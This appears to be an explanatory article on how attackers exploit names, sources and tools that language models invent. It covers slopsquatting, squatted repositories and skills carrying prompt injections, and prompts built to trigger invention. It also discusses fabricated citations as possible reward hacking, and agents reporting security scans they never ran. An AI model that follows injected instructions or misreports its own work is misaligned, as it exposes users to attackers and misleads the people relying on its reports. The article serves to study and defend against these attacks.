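# Hallucination as an attack surface: how attackers exploit the names, sources and tools that language models invent

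## What hallucination is and how it becomes a security weakness

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Sometimes a model's output presents something false as fact or refers to something that does not exist. Researchers call this a hallucination. Most hallucinations only mislead the reader, but some contain the name of a piece of software, a web address or a project on a code-hosting site. Most online services let anyone register an unused name, usually for little or no money. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one, use it to host something harmful, and wait for somebody to follow the model's advice.

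### Hallucination and abstention

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts, the model gave three different dates, none in the right season. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three well-known chatbots gave three different titles. All were wrong, but each sounded like something a computer scientist might write, so a reader would have had no reason to check.

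In both cases, abstention (saying "I don't know" instead of answering) would have been better. Models abstain least reliably where they have a knowledge gap, a subject on which they lack reliable knowledge but still tend to answer. A private person's birthday and a software project that appeared last month both fall into such gaps, but the software project is far more useful to an attacker.

### From text to action

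A chatbot can only suggest a name, but an agent, which is a language model connected to tools, can act on it. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to download a project and gives only its name. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, the computer's command line) and its inputs (the download command and the project's address). Other software, called the integration layer, checks the tool call, executes it and returns the result to the model.

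This arrangement does not guarantee that the address is right. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, the address of every repository (a project's stored code and files) includes its owner's name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, point out that users remember projects but forget who owns them, so the model has to fill in the owner's name. If it fills in the wrong one, the integration layer still receives a well-formed request.

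Names matter just as much when developers install packages, which are bundles of reusable code. Developers get packages from a registry, a public catalogue such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The developer types an install command and a name, and the installer fetches whatever the registry holds under that name. SLSA (2024), a project that sets security standards for software supply chains, explains that many installers identify a package only by its name, and that a hostile package can run its code during installation. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) add in *Package Hallucinations* that people can upload to these registries anonymously and with little oversight.

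Agents now have their own catalogues of skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent a task such as formatting a report. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one catalogue lists more than 1.7 million skills. Nobody can browse that many, so developers ask the agent which skill to use and install the one it names.

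Because a skill consists largely of plain-language instructions, attackers can also easily hide a prompt injection in it. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given it. For example, a calendar invitation might contain a sentence telling an AI assistant to send the recipient's files to a stranger. When the recipient asks for a summary of the day, the assistant reads the invitation and sends the files.

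### What an attacker needs from an error

A hallucination becomes a security weakness when an attacker can predict it, a person or program acts on it, and the attacker can control what it points to. Many hallucinations do not meet all three conditions.

The answer to the question about Kalai's birthday changed with every attempt, so an attacker could not have predicted it. Invented package names are more predictable because they often show persistence, meaning that the same name returns when a prompt is repeated. Spracklen and colleagues found that about 45% of invented package names came back every time. Different models can also invent the same names. MITRE's *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, concludes that an attacker who studies one model may be able to target users of another.

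Other errors recur but give attackers nothing to exploit. Kalai and colleagues asked a model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and it answered two or three each time. An attacker could predict that mistake fairly well, but a wrong count doesn't lead anyone to install anything. An invented package name, by contrast, often appears inside an install command that a developer can paste straight into a terminal. Agents may not wait for a person to run the command. Yuan and colleagues note that many agents approve skill installations automatically, and that confirmation prompts, when they appear, often show the skill's name without its instructions. The same agent can invent a skill's name, recommend it and later carry out the skill's instructions.

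People most easily overlook the condition of control, which requires that an attacker be able to claim the invented name. In March 2024, security researcher Bar Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reported many invented packages for the Go and .NET programming platforms, but an attacker could not have claimed all of them. Go has no central registry. Its packages are hosted at web addresses, and many of the invented addresses were under a username or domain that somebody else already owned. The .NET registry reserves certain prefixes, such as those for Microsoft and Google, and many of the invented names began with one of these. A high hallucination rate can therefore overstate the danger, because it includes names that no outsider could register.

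### The attack in four steps

Published descriptions of the attack vary from three to seven stages, mostly because some count each event on the victim's side separately. The common chain has four steps.

1. **Probe a model.** The attacker asks the sort of question that ordinary users ask. Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, took his from popular programming questions on the website Stack Overflow. The attacker whom Spira and colleagues describe begins with public lists of trending projects.
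2. **Find inventions that recur.** The attacker discards the names that really exist and counts how often each of the others returns. For Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks played this part themselves, with 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. They gave priority to web domains that a model repeated even at its least random setting, and to domains that two different models both produced.
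3. **Register the name or plant the evidence.** MITRE's *Publish Hallucinated Entities* lists software packages, websites and email addresses among the things an attacker might create to match an invention. This can go quickly. Unit 42 observed domains that carried malicious content within hours of their registration.
4. **Wait.** Sooner or later a user or an agent with a similar request receives the same name and fetches whatever the attacker has put there.

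The attacker never needs access to the victim's computer, the model's inner workings or the provider's systems. Spira and colleagues assume only that the attacker can learn from public trend lists which projects are popular and can publish on an open platform. Yuan and colleagues likewise describe an attacker who is an ordinary user of the same agents and registries as everyone else. ClawHub, one of the skill registries they examined, accepts publishers whose accounts are a week old.

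An attacker who exploits an invented name cannot choose the victims. Even so, Spira and colleagues argue that invented names remove an old limit on prompt injection. Attackers could already reach a particular person by email or calendar invitation if that person's AI system read them, but reaching many people was harder. Few agents would visit an obscure website containing hostile text, and getting the text onto a popular site usually meant breaking into it first. With invented names, many agents go looking for a popular project, and some fetch the attacker's material instead because the model gets the project's name wrong.

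### Invented names and invented evidence

Attackers can exploit hallucination in two ways. One is to claim an identifier that a model has invented, such as the name of a package, domain, repository or skill. This is a form of name squatting, which means registering a name to receive traffic or installations meant for something else. The harm depends on what the attacker publishes under the name. A package can run malicious code, a domain can show a fake login page, and a repository or skill can carry a prompt injection.

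The other route relies on people believing invented evidence. A model may cite a study that nobody wrote, or an agent may report the result of a tool that it never ran. Suppose an agent tells its user that a security scan found nothing wrong with a downloaded file, but no scan took place. If the user believes the report, whoever planted the file benefits without having had to register a name. MITRE's *Citations*, another entry in the same catalogue, covers making an AI system's answer look trustworthy by attaching the wrong source, making up a source, or correctly citing material that the attacker supplied.

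The two routes call for different kinds of checking. Searching for a made-up study is normally enough to expose it, unless the attacker has planted a document for the search to find. A search won't expose a squatted package, because the package exists once the attacker has registered its name. Spracklen and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a list of existing packages to vet a model's suggestions. The malicious package passes that check, and convincing documentation may reassure even a careful developer who looks further.

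### How the attack differs from typosquatting and dependency confusion

Attackers exploited confusion over software names long before language models began to recommend packages. In typosquatting, they register misspelled versions of popular names and wait for people to make the same mistake, such as leaving out a hyphen, swapping two letters or typing a character that looks like another. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) gives the example of lodash, a widely used JavaScript package. A search for similar names found that somebody had already registered "lodas" and a version with the digit 1 in place of the first letter.

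Dependency confusion relies on leaked internal names. Many companies keep their own packages in a private registry, under names that don't exist in the public one. An attacker who discovers such a name, perhaps in code that the company has released, registers it in the public registry. A company computer that looks in the wrong registry then fetches the attacker's version. The security researcher Alex Birsan made the technique famous in February 2021 by using it, with harmless code, against Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

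In slopsquatting, an attacker registers software package names that models invent. Because the model makes the mistake, the attack can work even if the user copies the name correctly and the company has configured its registries correctly. Unlike in dependency confusion, the attacker does not have to investigate a particular company, because anyone can get the invented names by prompting a public model.

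Invented names are also harder to detect than typing errors. A typing error usually produces something close to the intended word, so registries can look for typosquatting by comparing spellings, but an invented name need not resemble any real one. The invented skill names that Yuan and colleagues collected were a median of six edits (single-character changes) from the nearest real skill, far too many for such filters to catch. Existing tools already missed other kinds of confusing names. In *Beyond Typosquatting*, Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) studied package names that people might confuse for reasons other than a typing slip, and found that the tools missed the large majority of them.

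The boundary between slopsquatting and typosquatting is not perfectly sharp. In August 2024, SLSA treated names that language models invent as one more source that typosquatters could use. That is reasonable for the registration step, which is much the same in both attacks. But to predict which name to register, a slopsquatter needs to know how a model answers rather than how people type.

### From packages to domains, repositories and skills

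Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, demonstrated the whole attack in June 2023. He asked ChatGPT common "how to" programming questions, and for almost 30% of them it recommended at least one package that did not exist. He then published a harmless package under one of the invented names, posed as a victim by asking a similar question, and got the same recommendation for a package that could now be installed.

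In a 2024 follow-up, Lanyado tested whether people would download a package with a hallucinated name. He published an empty Python package under a wrong name that models kept giving for a tool made by the AI company Hugging Face. He counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, using a second dummy package to estimate how many came from automated scanners. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, and cautions that nobody knows whether the downloads resulted from AI-generated code. Some developers may indeed have copied the name from other people, since Lanyado found installation instructions containing it in a research repository at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

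Seth Larson, who works on Python's security, suggested the technique's usual name, "slopsquatting", in April 2025. He was discussing registries' logs of failed requests, which in effect list names that people have tried to install and nobody yet owns. The word combines "AI slop", slang for low-quality machine-made content, with "typosquatting", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks* (2025).

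Researchers have since applied the idea beyond packages. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* describes a warning from the internet security company Netcraft that chatbots sometimes give an address nobody has claimed when simply asked for a company's login page. In June 2026, Unit 42 introduced the term "phantom domain" for a web domain that a model invents and an attacker has registered or could register, and reported that attackers were already using some. A month later, Spira and colleagues extended the attack to repositories and skills, and Yuan and colleagues published their large study of invented skill names.

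The newer work also covers attacks on the agent itself. In the package research, the danger lay mainly in the code that a model wrote, which caused harm when a developer installed the packages it named. In the attack that Spira and colleagues describe, the agent fetches the squatted repository or skill during a user's task, reads the instructions hidden inside, and may carry them out immediately.

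## Why models invent names and sources when their knowledge runs out

Models invent names, and often repeat their inventions, partly because of how they write text and partly because of how developers train and test them.

### Completing a pattern without the fact

A language model writes in tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, given the text so far. The software running the model picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step checks a registry or a library catalogue, so the same calculation produces both real and invented names.

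Suppose a developer asks for a Python package that reads an obscure file format. The training text contains many answers to similar questions, and most include an install command followed by a package name. So the model writes an install command, and a name is then the most likely continuation. If the training text often mentioned a suitable package, its name gets most of the probability. Otherwise, because the probabilities at each step must add up to one, much of the probability goes to fragments that are common in package names, such as the abbreviation of the file format or the letters "py". Each fragment the model writes makes some continuations more likely than others, until the name is complete. The model could also write "I don't know of such a package", but the training text contains few replies like that because people who can't answer a forum question mostly don't post.

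The same thing happens when a model has to fill in a repository's owner. Many projects belong to an account with the same name as the project or to a well-known company in the field, so the model is most likely to guess one of those. A DOI, the permanent code that identifies a published paper, also has a predictable part. It starts with "10." and a number that usually stands for the publisher, followed by a slash and an ending that the publisher chooses. A model can learn the publisher's number well because it recurs in thousands of references, but each ending belongs to only one paper. Many publishers build the ending from a journal abbreviation, a year and a serial number, and a model can follow that format and still get the serial number wrong.

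Invented names and sources look right because the model has seen their format many times, and the format is all a reader can judge at a glance. The errors are in the arbitrary details, which the reader can check only by looking them up.

Kalai and colleagues formalize this intuition by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that writes text can also judge statements, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set cutoff. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging. When no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model judges wrongly half the time, so nearly everything it writes on the subject will be wrong.

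For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the proof implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that appears only once to estimate how much of a population remains unseen. The prediction assumes that the training text has no mistakes. Real training text has many, which should raise the error rate.

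The 20% figure does not apply to package names, because they are not fully arbitrary. Naming conventions leave the model with fewer plausible guesses, so it is sometimes right, and its wrong guesses are more likely to recur. A guessed birthday can fall on any of 365 dates, while a guessed package name is likely to be one of a few conventional combinations. This probably explains why the model gave Adam Kalai a new birthday at every attempt, while many invented package names recur. Names also recur when a model runs at its least random setting, because the software then always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt normally produces the same name.

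Some researchers go further and call hallucination inevitable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) relays a formal proof that any computable model must hallucinate. For any given model, the proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the model's outputs on at least one question. However, it allows only one correct output per question and counts any other as a hallucination, normally including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues do not count abstention as an error. They point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and abstain from everything else. It would never hallucinate, although few people would want it as an assistant. The proof therefore doesn't explain why models abstain so rarely when they could.

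### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, often with the aim of reducing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this aim. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever there is any chance of being right.

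Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. A model that always guessed would outscore an otherwise identical model that admitted uncertainty, so developers competing for high scores have a reason to prefer the one that guesses.

With a penalty for errors, answering beats abstaining only above a certain level of confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% confident when *k* = 1, or more than 75% confident when *k* = 3. The table gives the average score from answering at three levels of confidence.

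| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the penalty *k* for a wrong answer is 1, a model that is 60% sure of a package name should give it. If *k* is 3, the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a wrong answer, and that this harm varies too much between uses for everyone to agree on a penalty.

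If a model declines to name a package in an install command, the developer spends a few minutes searching, but if it gives a wrong name, the developer may run an attacker's code. If a wrong name did 99 times as much harm as a right name did good, the model should name a package only when it is more than 99% sure.

A threshold also helps only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and post-training can weaken that link. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where confidence closely matched accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. Their argument about incentives establishes which behaviour the scoring rewards, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the behaviour changed.

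### Internal signals for familiar names

To abstain at the right moments, a model must internally process names it has facts about differently from names it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a difference in three fairly small open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which have 2, 9 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They asked the Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

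The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at once. Some signals were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same signals distinguished the two across all four kinds of name. The "unknown" signal was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

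To test whether these signals affect what a model writes, the researchers altered them in the chat versions of the models and asked 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost every time. The same change could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the signal from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The two larger models showed weaker effects in the same direction.

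In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Signals that favour a "can't answer" reply are active by default when a user asks a question, and signals for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but abstains when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" signals for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

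They also examined a hallucination that they had not induced. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. It abstained when they asked about a less famous researcher. In the Karpathy case, some of the signals for familiar names were weakly active, and the model eventually abstained when those signals were suppressed strongly enough. Recognizing the name was apparently enough to weaken the default refusal, even though the model lacked the fact that the question asked for.

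A request for a popular repository can work the same way, because the project may be familiar while its owner is not. This is an inference, since neither team tested software names. The explanation is also incomplete. The Anthropic researchers had to change the signals by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" signals was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

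### Whether post-training rewards fake citations

If training rewards answers that look well supported, and nobody checks the support, models might learn to supply fake sources. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal, here an answer with citations, while doing worse on the goal itself, here an answer that real sources support. Naboulsi preregistered the study by publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before putting any questions to the models.

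The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of them asked for well-known sources, a third for real but obscure ones and a third for sources that do not exist. Naboulsi put them to twelve open checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They came from three model families, each with one base model and three successive stages of post-training. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

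- a neutral prompt;
- a prompt asking for at least two academic citations;
- a prompt saying that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation;
- a prompt asking for a long answer without mentioning sources.

In post-trained models, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34% under the neutral prompt to 74%. Asking for a long answer raised it only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the rise. In the three base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to below 1%, but this doesn't show that they were more careful, because they mostly stopped citing anything. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, post-trained models still fabricated more when asked for citations, but so did one of the new checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B.

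On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation also rose over post-training, from about 5% in base models to 57% after the last stage. Most of the increase came in the first stage, in which developers train a model on example answers.

Naboulsi had predicted that if models fabricate because training rewards it, the increase would be steepest for obscure sources, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to have memorized it. But the increase was no steeper for these than for well-known sources. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so this result was weak evidence against the prediction. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

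Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would reward the behaviour. He trained a simple scoring model on surface features, such as the number and format of citations, without information on whether the citations existed. The model scored the post-trained answer above the base model's answer in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that share fell to 52%, close to chance. The scoring model was therefore rewarding the number of citations rather than convincing detail.

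Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. The study compared finished checkpoints and never changed the reward during training, so it cannot show that the reward caused the fabrication. Post-trained models may simply follow instructions better, and a model that follows a request for sources but cannot look any up will invent some.

The exact percentages are also less certain than the differences between conditions. An AI judge with web search decided whether most of the doubtful citations existed. In a hand-checked sample, the pipeline caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and about a fifth of its "fabricated" verdicts were wrong. Naboulsi did all the hand checks alone. The study included no closed commercial models, and the largest open model it tested had 72 billion parameters, so its rates should not be applied to the strongest models of late 2026.

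### How an accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests current models with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer without web search or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

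The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, which also include abstentions and a small number of partly correct answers. Because the rate leaves out every question the model got right, it doesn't measure how often a user will see a wrong answer.

This explains a result that otherwise looks contradictory. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best accuracy, at 79%. It also has the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Out of every 100 questions, then, the model gets 79 right and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. The other 9 are abstentions or partly correct answers. The hallucination rate is 12 divided by the 21 questions that it did not get right, or about 57%. (Because the published scores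 are rounded, the true figure could lie anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

A weaker model might get 20 questions right and 24 wrong, and abstain from the other 56. Its hallucination rate would be 24 out of 80, or 30%, roughly half that of Claude Fable 5.2, but it would give twice as many wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest measured rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, 8%. A model that knows little can therefore have a low rate if it abstains often. Someone who asks a typical mix of questions should care more about the share of all answers that are wrong, while an attacker who deliberately asks about knowledge gaps cares more about the hallucination rate.

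The net score deducts one point for each error, so it is the *k* = 1 rule, under which guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the question set, Claude Fable 5.1 raised accuracy to 67.2%, from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers increased from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. This 1.8-point increase offset the 1.8-point gain in accuracy, so the net score stayed the same. At *k* = 3, the same changes would have lowered the score.

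Models have nonetheless improved a lot. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. The best score is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Much of that progress comes from models knowing more. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that accuracy rises strongly with size among models with public weights. More knowledge shrinks the gaps attackers can use, but a model's training text can't include a project that appeared after its training ended.

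### Why different models invent the same name

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why different models invent some of the same things: the models share training text, and they apply naming conventions too broadly. Researchers have not proven either explanation.

Developers train different models on much of the same public text, including web pages, forum answers and open-source code, so several models can learn the same wrong name. Kalai and colleagues list errors in training text among the known sources of model errors. Such errors do get into public code, as Lanyado showed when he found a wrong package name in Alibaba's installation instructions. Errors may also spread if people publish one model's output and developers then train other models on it.

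Naming conventions can lead different models to invent the same wrong name, even if it appears nowhere. Similarly, a child who has learned to form the past tense with "-ed" may say "goed" without ever having heard it. Python programmers import the machine-learning library scikit-learn as "sklearn", but the package to install is called "scikit-learn". A model that has learned that the two names usually match will get the package name wrong when they differ, and another model that has learned the same convention is likely to make the same mistake. Two models may also both assume that a project's owner has the same name as the project.

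Both explanations predict that two models will agree, so agreement alone cannot show which is correct. A better test would use a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2, one of the families in Naboulsi's study. Researchers could search that text for the names the model invents. If a name appears there, that would suggest the model copied it, and if not, that the model built it from a convention. The answer matters for defence because developers can remove a wrong name from training text far more easily than they can stop a model from extending a convention that is usually right.

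## Prompts built to trigger invention

An elicitation attack is a prompt designed to make a model hallucinate, usually by steering it into a knowledge gap. Attackers can question a model privately to find out what it invents, as in the first two steps of the attack described earlier. They can also insert such a prompt into a victim's session, for instance in a document that the victim asks an assistant to summarize, so that the victim receives the false answer. They can word the inserted prompt freely, but they first need a way into the session.

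### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest way to trigger invention is to ask about a recent or obscure subject. A model's training text won't include which song closed a village school's concert last month, but the model may well name one if asked. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, found fewer hallucinations in Python than in the other programming languages it covered, which fits the abundance of public Python code. Very new software repositories have the same effect as obscure ones. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that questions about similarly named people or places, exact numbers and specialist details draw more hallucinations than straightforward factual questions.

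A false premise can lead a model to invent an answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. "Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize?" asks for a reason that doesn't exist, because she accepted it. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes tests in which models mostly complied with illogical medical requests, although they had the information they needed to object. *PHRBench* (2026) measured how 18 models reasoned after reading false statements in a prompt, and their performance fell consistently. Larger models corrected the falsehood more often, but successful corrections were still fairly rare.

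Some questions can't be answered, such as how many birds flew over Paris on 1 May 1820. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that called for abstention, including questions with unknown answers, missing details or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), the internal states of these reasoning models differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, but the models still fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

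A format can also leave no room for "I don't know". Suppose a form asks for the mood of a meeting and accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", while the notes list nothing but who attended. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, built a test on this principle. Thirteen models read a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted. Usman kept the post and the question the same and changed only the format of the answer:

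| Model | Free prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of responses that invented a reaction. Haiku scored zero on the strict form because it refused to fill it in and wrote an explanation instead, which would stop most software expecting a completed form. Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. GPT-5.5 is a striking example, but most of the open models also invented a reaction nearly every time in prose, so the form could raise their rates only slightly.

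In a second test, with untranscribed customer calls, GPT-5.5 chose a mood from the fixed list in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field. The danger is therefore mainly in fields that can't hold a caveat. Tool calls also have required inputs, and Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, found that models tended to make up a missing input rather than withhold the call. Asking for brevity can also leave too little room for a correction. In the same study, 11 of 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%, when told to answer concisely.

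Finally, a prompt can appeal to authority by attributing a false premise to an expert, as in "My geography professor says Sydney is Australia's capital. Why did the government choose it?" The capital is Canberra. In Phare, a confident tone alone made ten of the 17 models significantly worse at rebutting false or controversial claims, by up to 15%. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which users pressed models to accept wrong answers about medical images and were most effective when they posed as senior physicians.

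Other kinds of social pressure can backfire. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, researchers gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. heise's *Medical False Statements* reports that models became almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept a claim when the prompt said that many people supported it. An expert's endorsement made them slightly more likely to accept it. Medical Brief puts acceptance of expert-endorsed claims at 34.6%. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) says that mistakes in realistic discharge notes fooled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations.

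### A false detail planted in a patient's case

Some of the same researchers had earlier tested false premises more directly. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, which physicians checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or medical condition. The researchers wrote short and long versions with identical medical content and collected 5,400 responses from six models. They counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

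HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives examples of invented medical details, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and Helkand disease, which a chatbot described as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhea.

Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%. The researchers then added what Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. The average rate across all models fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%. Running the models at their least random setting made no significant difference, as one would expect if the premise, rather than chance, causes the hallucinations. Short cases had slightly higher odds of hallucination than long ones.

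A newer model, GPT-5, did worse without the warning and much better with it. In Omar, Agbareia and colleagues' *New Model, Old Risks* (2025), it adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs without the warning prompt and 7.67% with it. The model was evidently able to question the detail, but usually did so only when the prompt warned it to.

The result is relevant to both uses of elicitation. Anyone can privately test which made-up details a model will elaborate on. An attacker who could edit a patient's record could also plant such a detail for a doctor's AI assistant to read, although the researchers wrote the prompts themselves and didn't test how an outsider would insert one.

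### Do sensitive subjects produce more invention?

The evidence is weak for the common claim that models invent more on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and politics, though rates this high seem to support it. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports OpenAI's own hallucination rates for realistic health questions, which were 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5 when it takes longer to think. With a planted detail, the rates were 53% for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-5. The tests counted different things under different settings, but both were about medicine, so the subject alone can't account for the high rates.

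Comparisons between subjects don't show that models consistently hallucinate more on sensitive ones either. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) sorted real conversations into 21 topics. Mathematics and calendar questions had the highest hallucination rate, at 60%. Health had a rate of 36%, and a group that combined philosophy, definitions and legal concepts had no hallucinations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models invented 26.6% of references in AI research, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Rates were generally lower in fields with more literature freely available online, which is the paper's explanation for the differences. They don't seem to follow how sensitive each field is.

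Two studies each looked at differences within one sensitive field. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) examined responses to 2,075 mental-health prompts. The hallucination rate was 10.9% for questions about particular medications and zero for the 98 about administrative and legal concerns. The strongest predictors were the prompt's length and whether it came from a natural setting. In political news, *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) found that inventions clustered on contested topics, including presidential elections, immigration and gun control. This is the best support for the claim, but the study compared political topics only with each other, so it can't show whether politics is worse than, say, sport.

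Hallucination in law is hard to measure. HalluScore left law out because the researchers could not always settle on a single correct answer. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) singles out medicine and law because errors there can injure patients or create legal liability. That is a good reason to worry about these errors, but it does not show how often they occur. A fair test would compare sensitive and ordinary questions that are equally obscure and similarly worded, which none of these studies did.

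### SECA: rewording a question until the answer is wrong

Researchers can also search for triggers automatically. Older methods often produced strings of nonsense, or changed the question enough that a different answer was to be expected. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for rewordings that keep the question's meaning and that a person might plausibly write. For example, "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" can become a question about which number gives 24 when doubled, but changing the equation to 24 = 3*p* would not count because it changes the problem.

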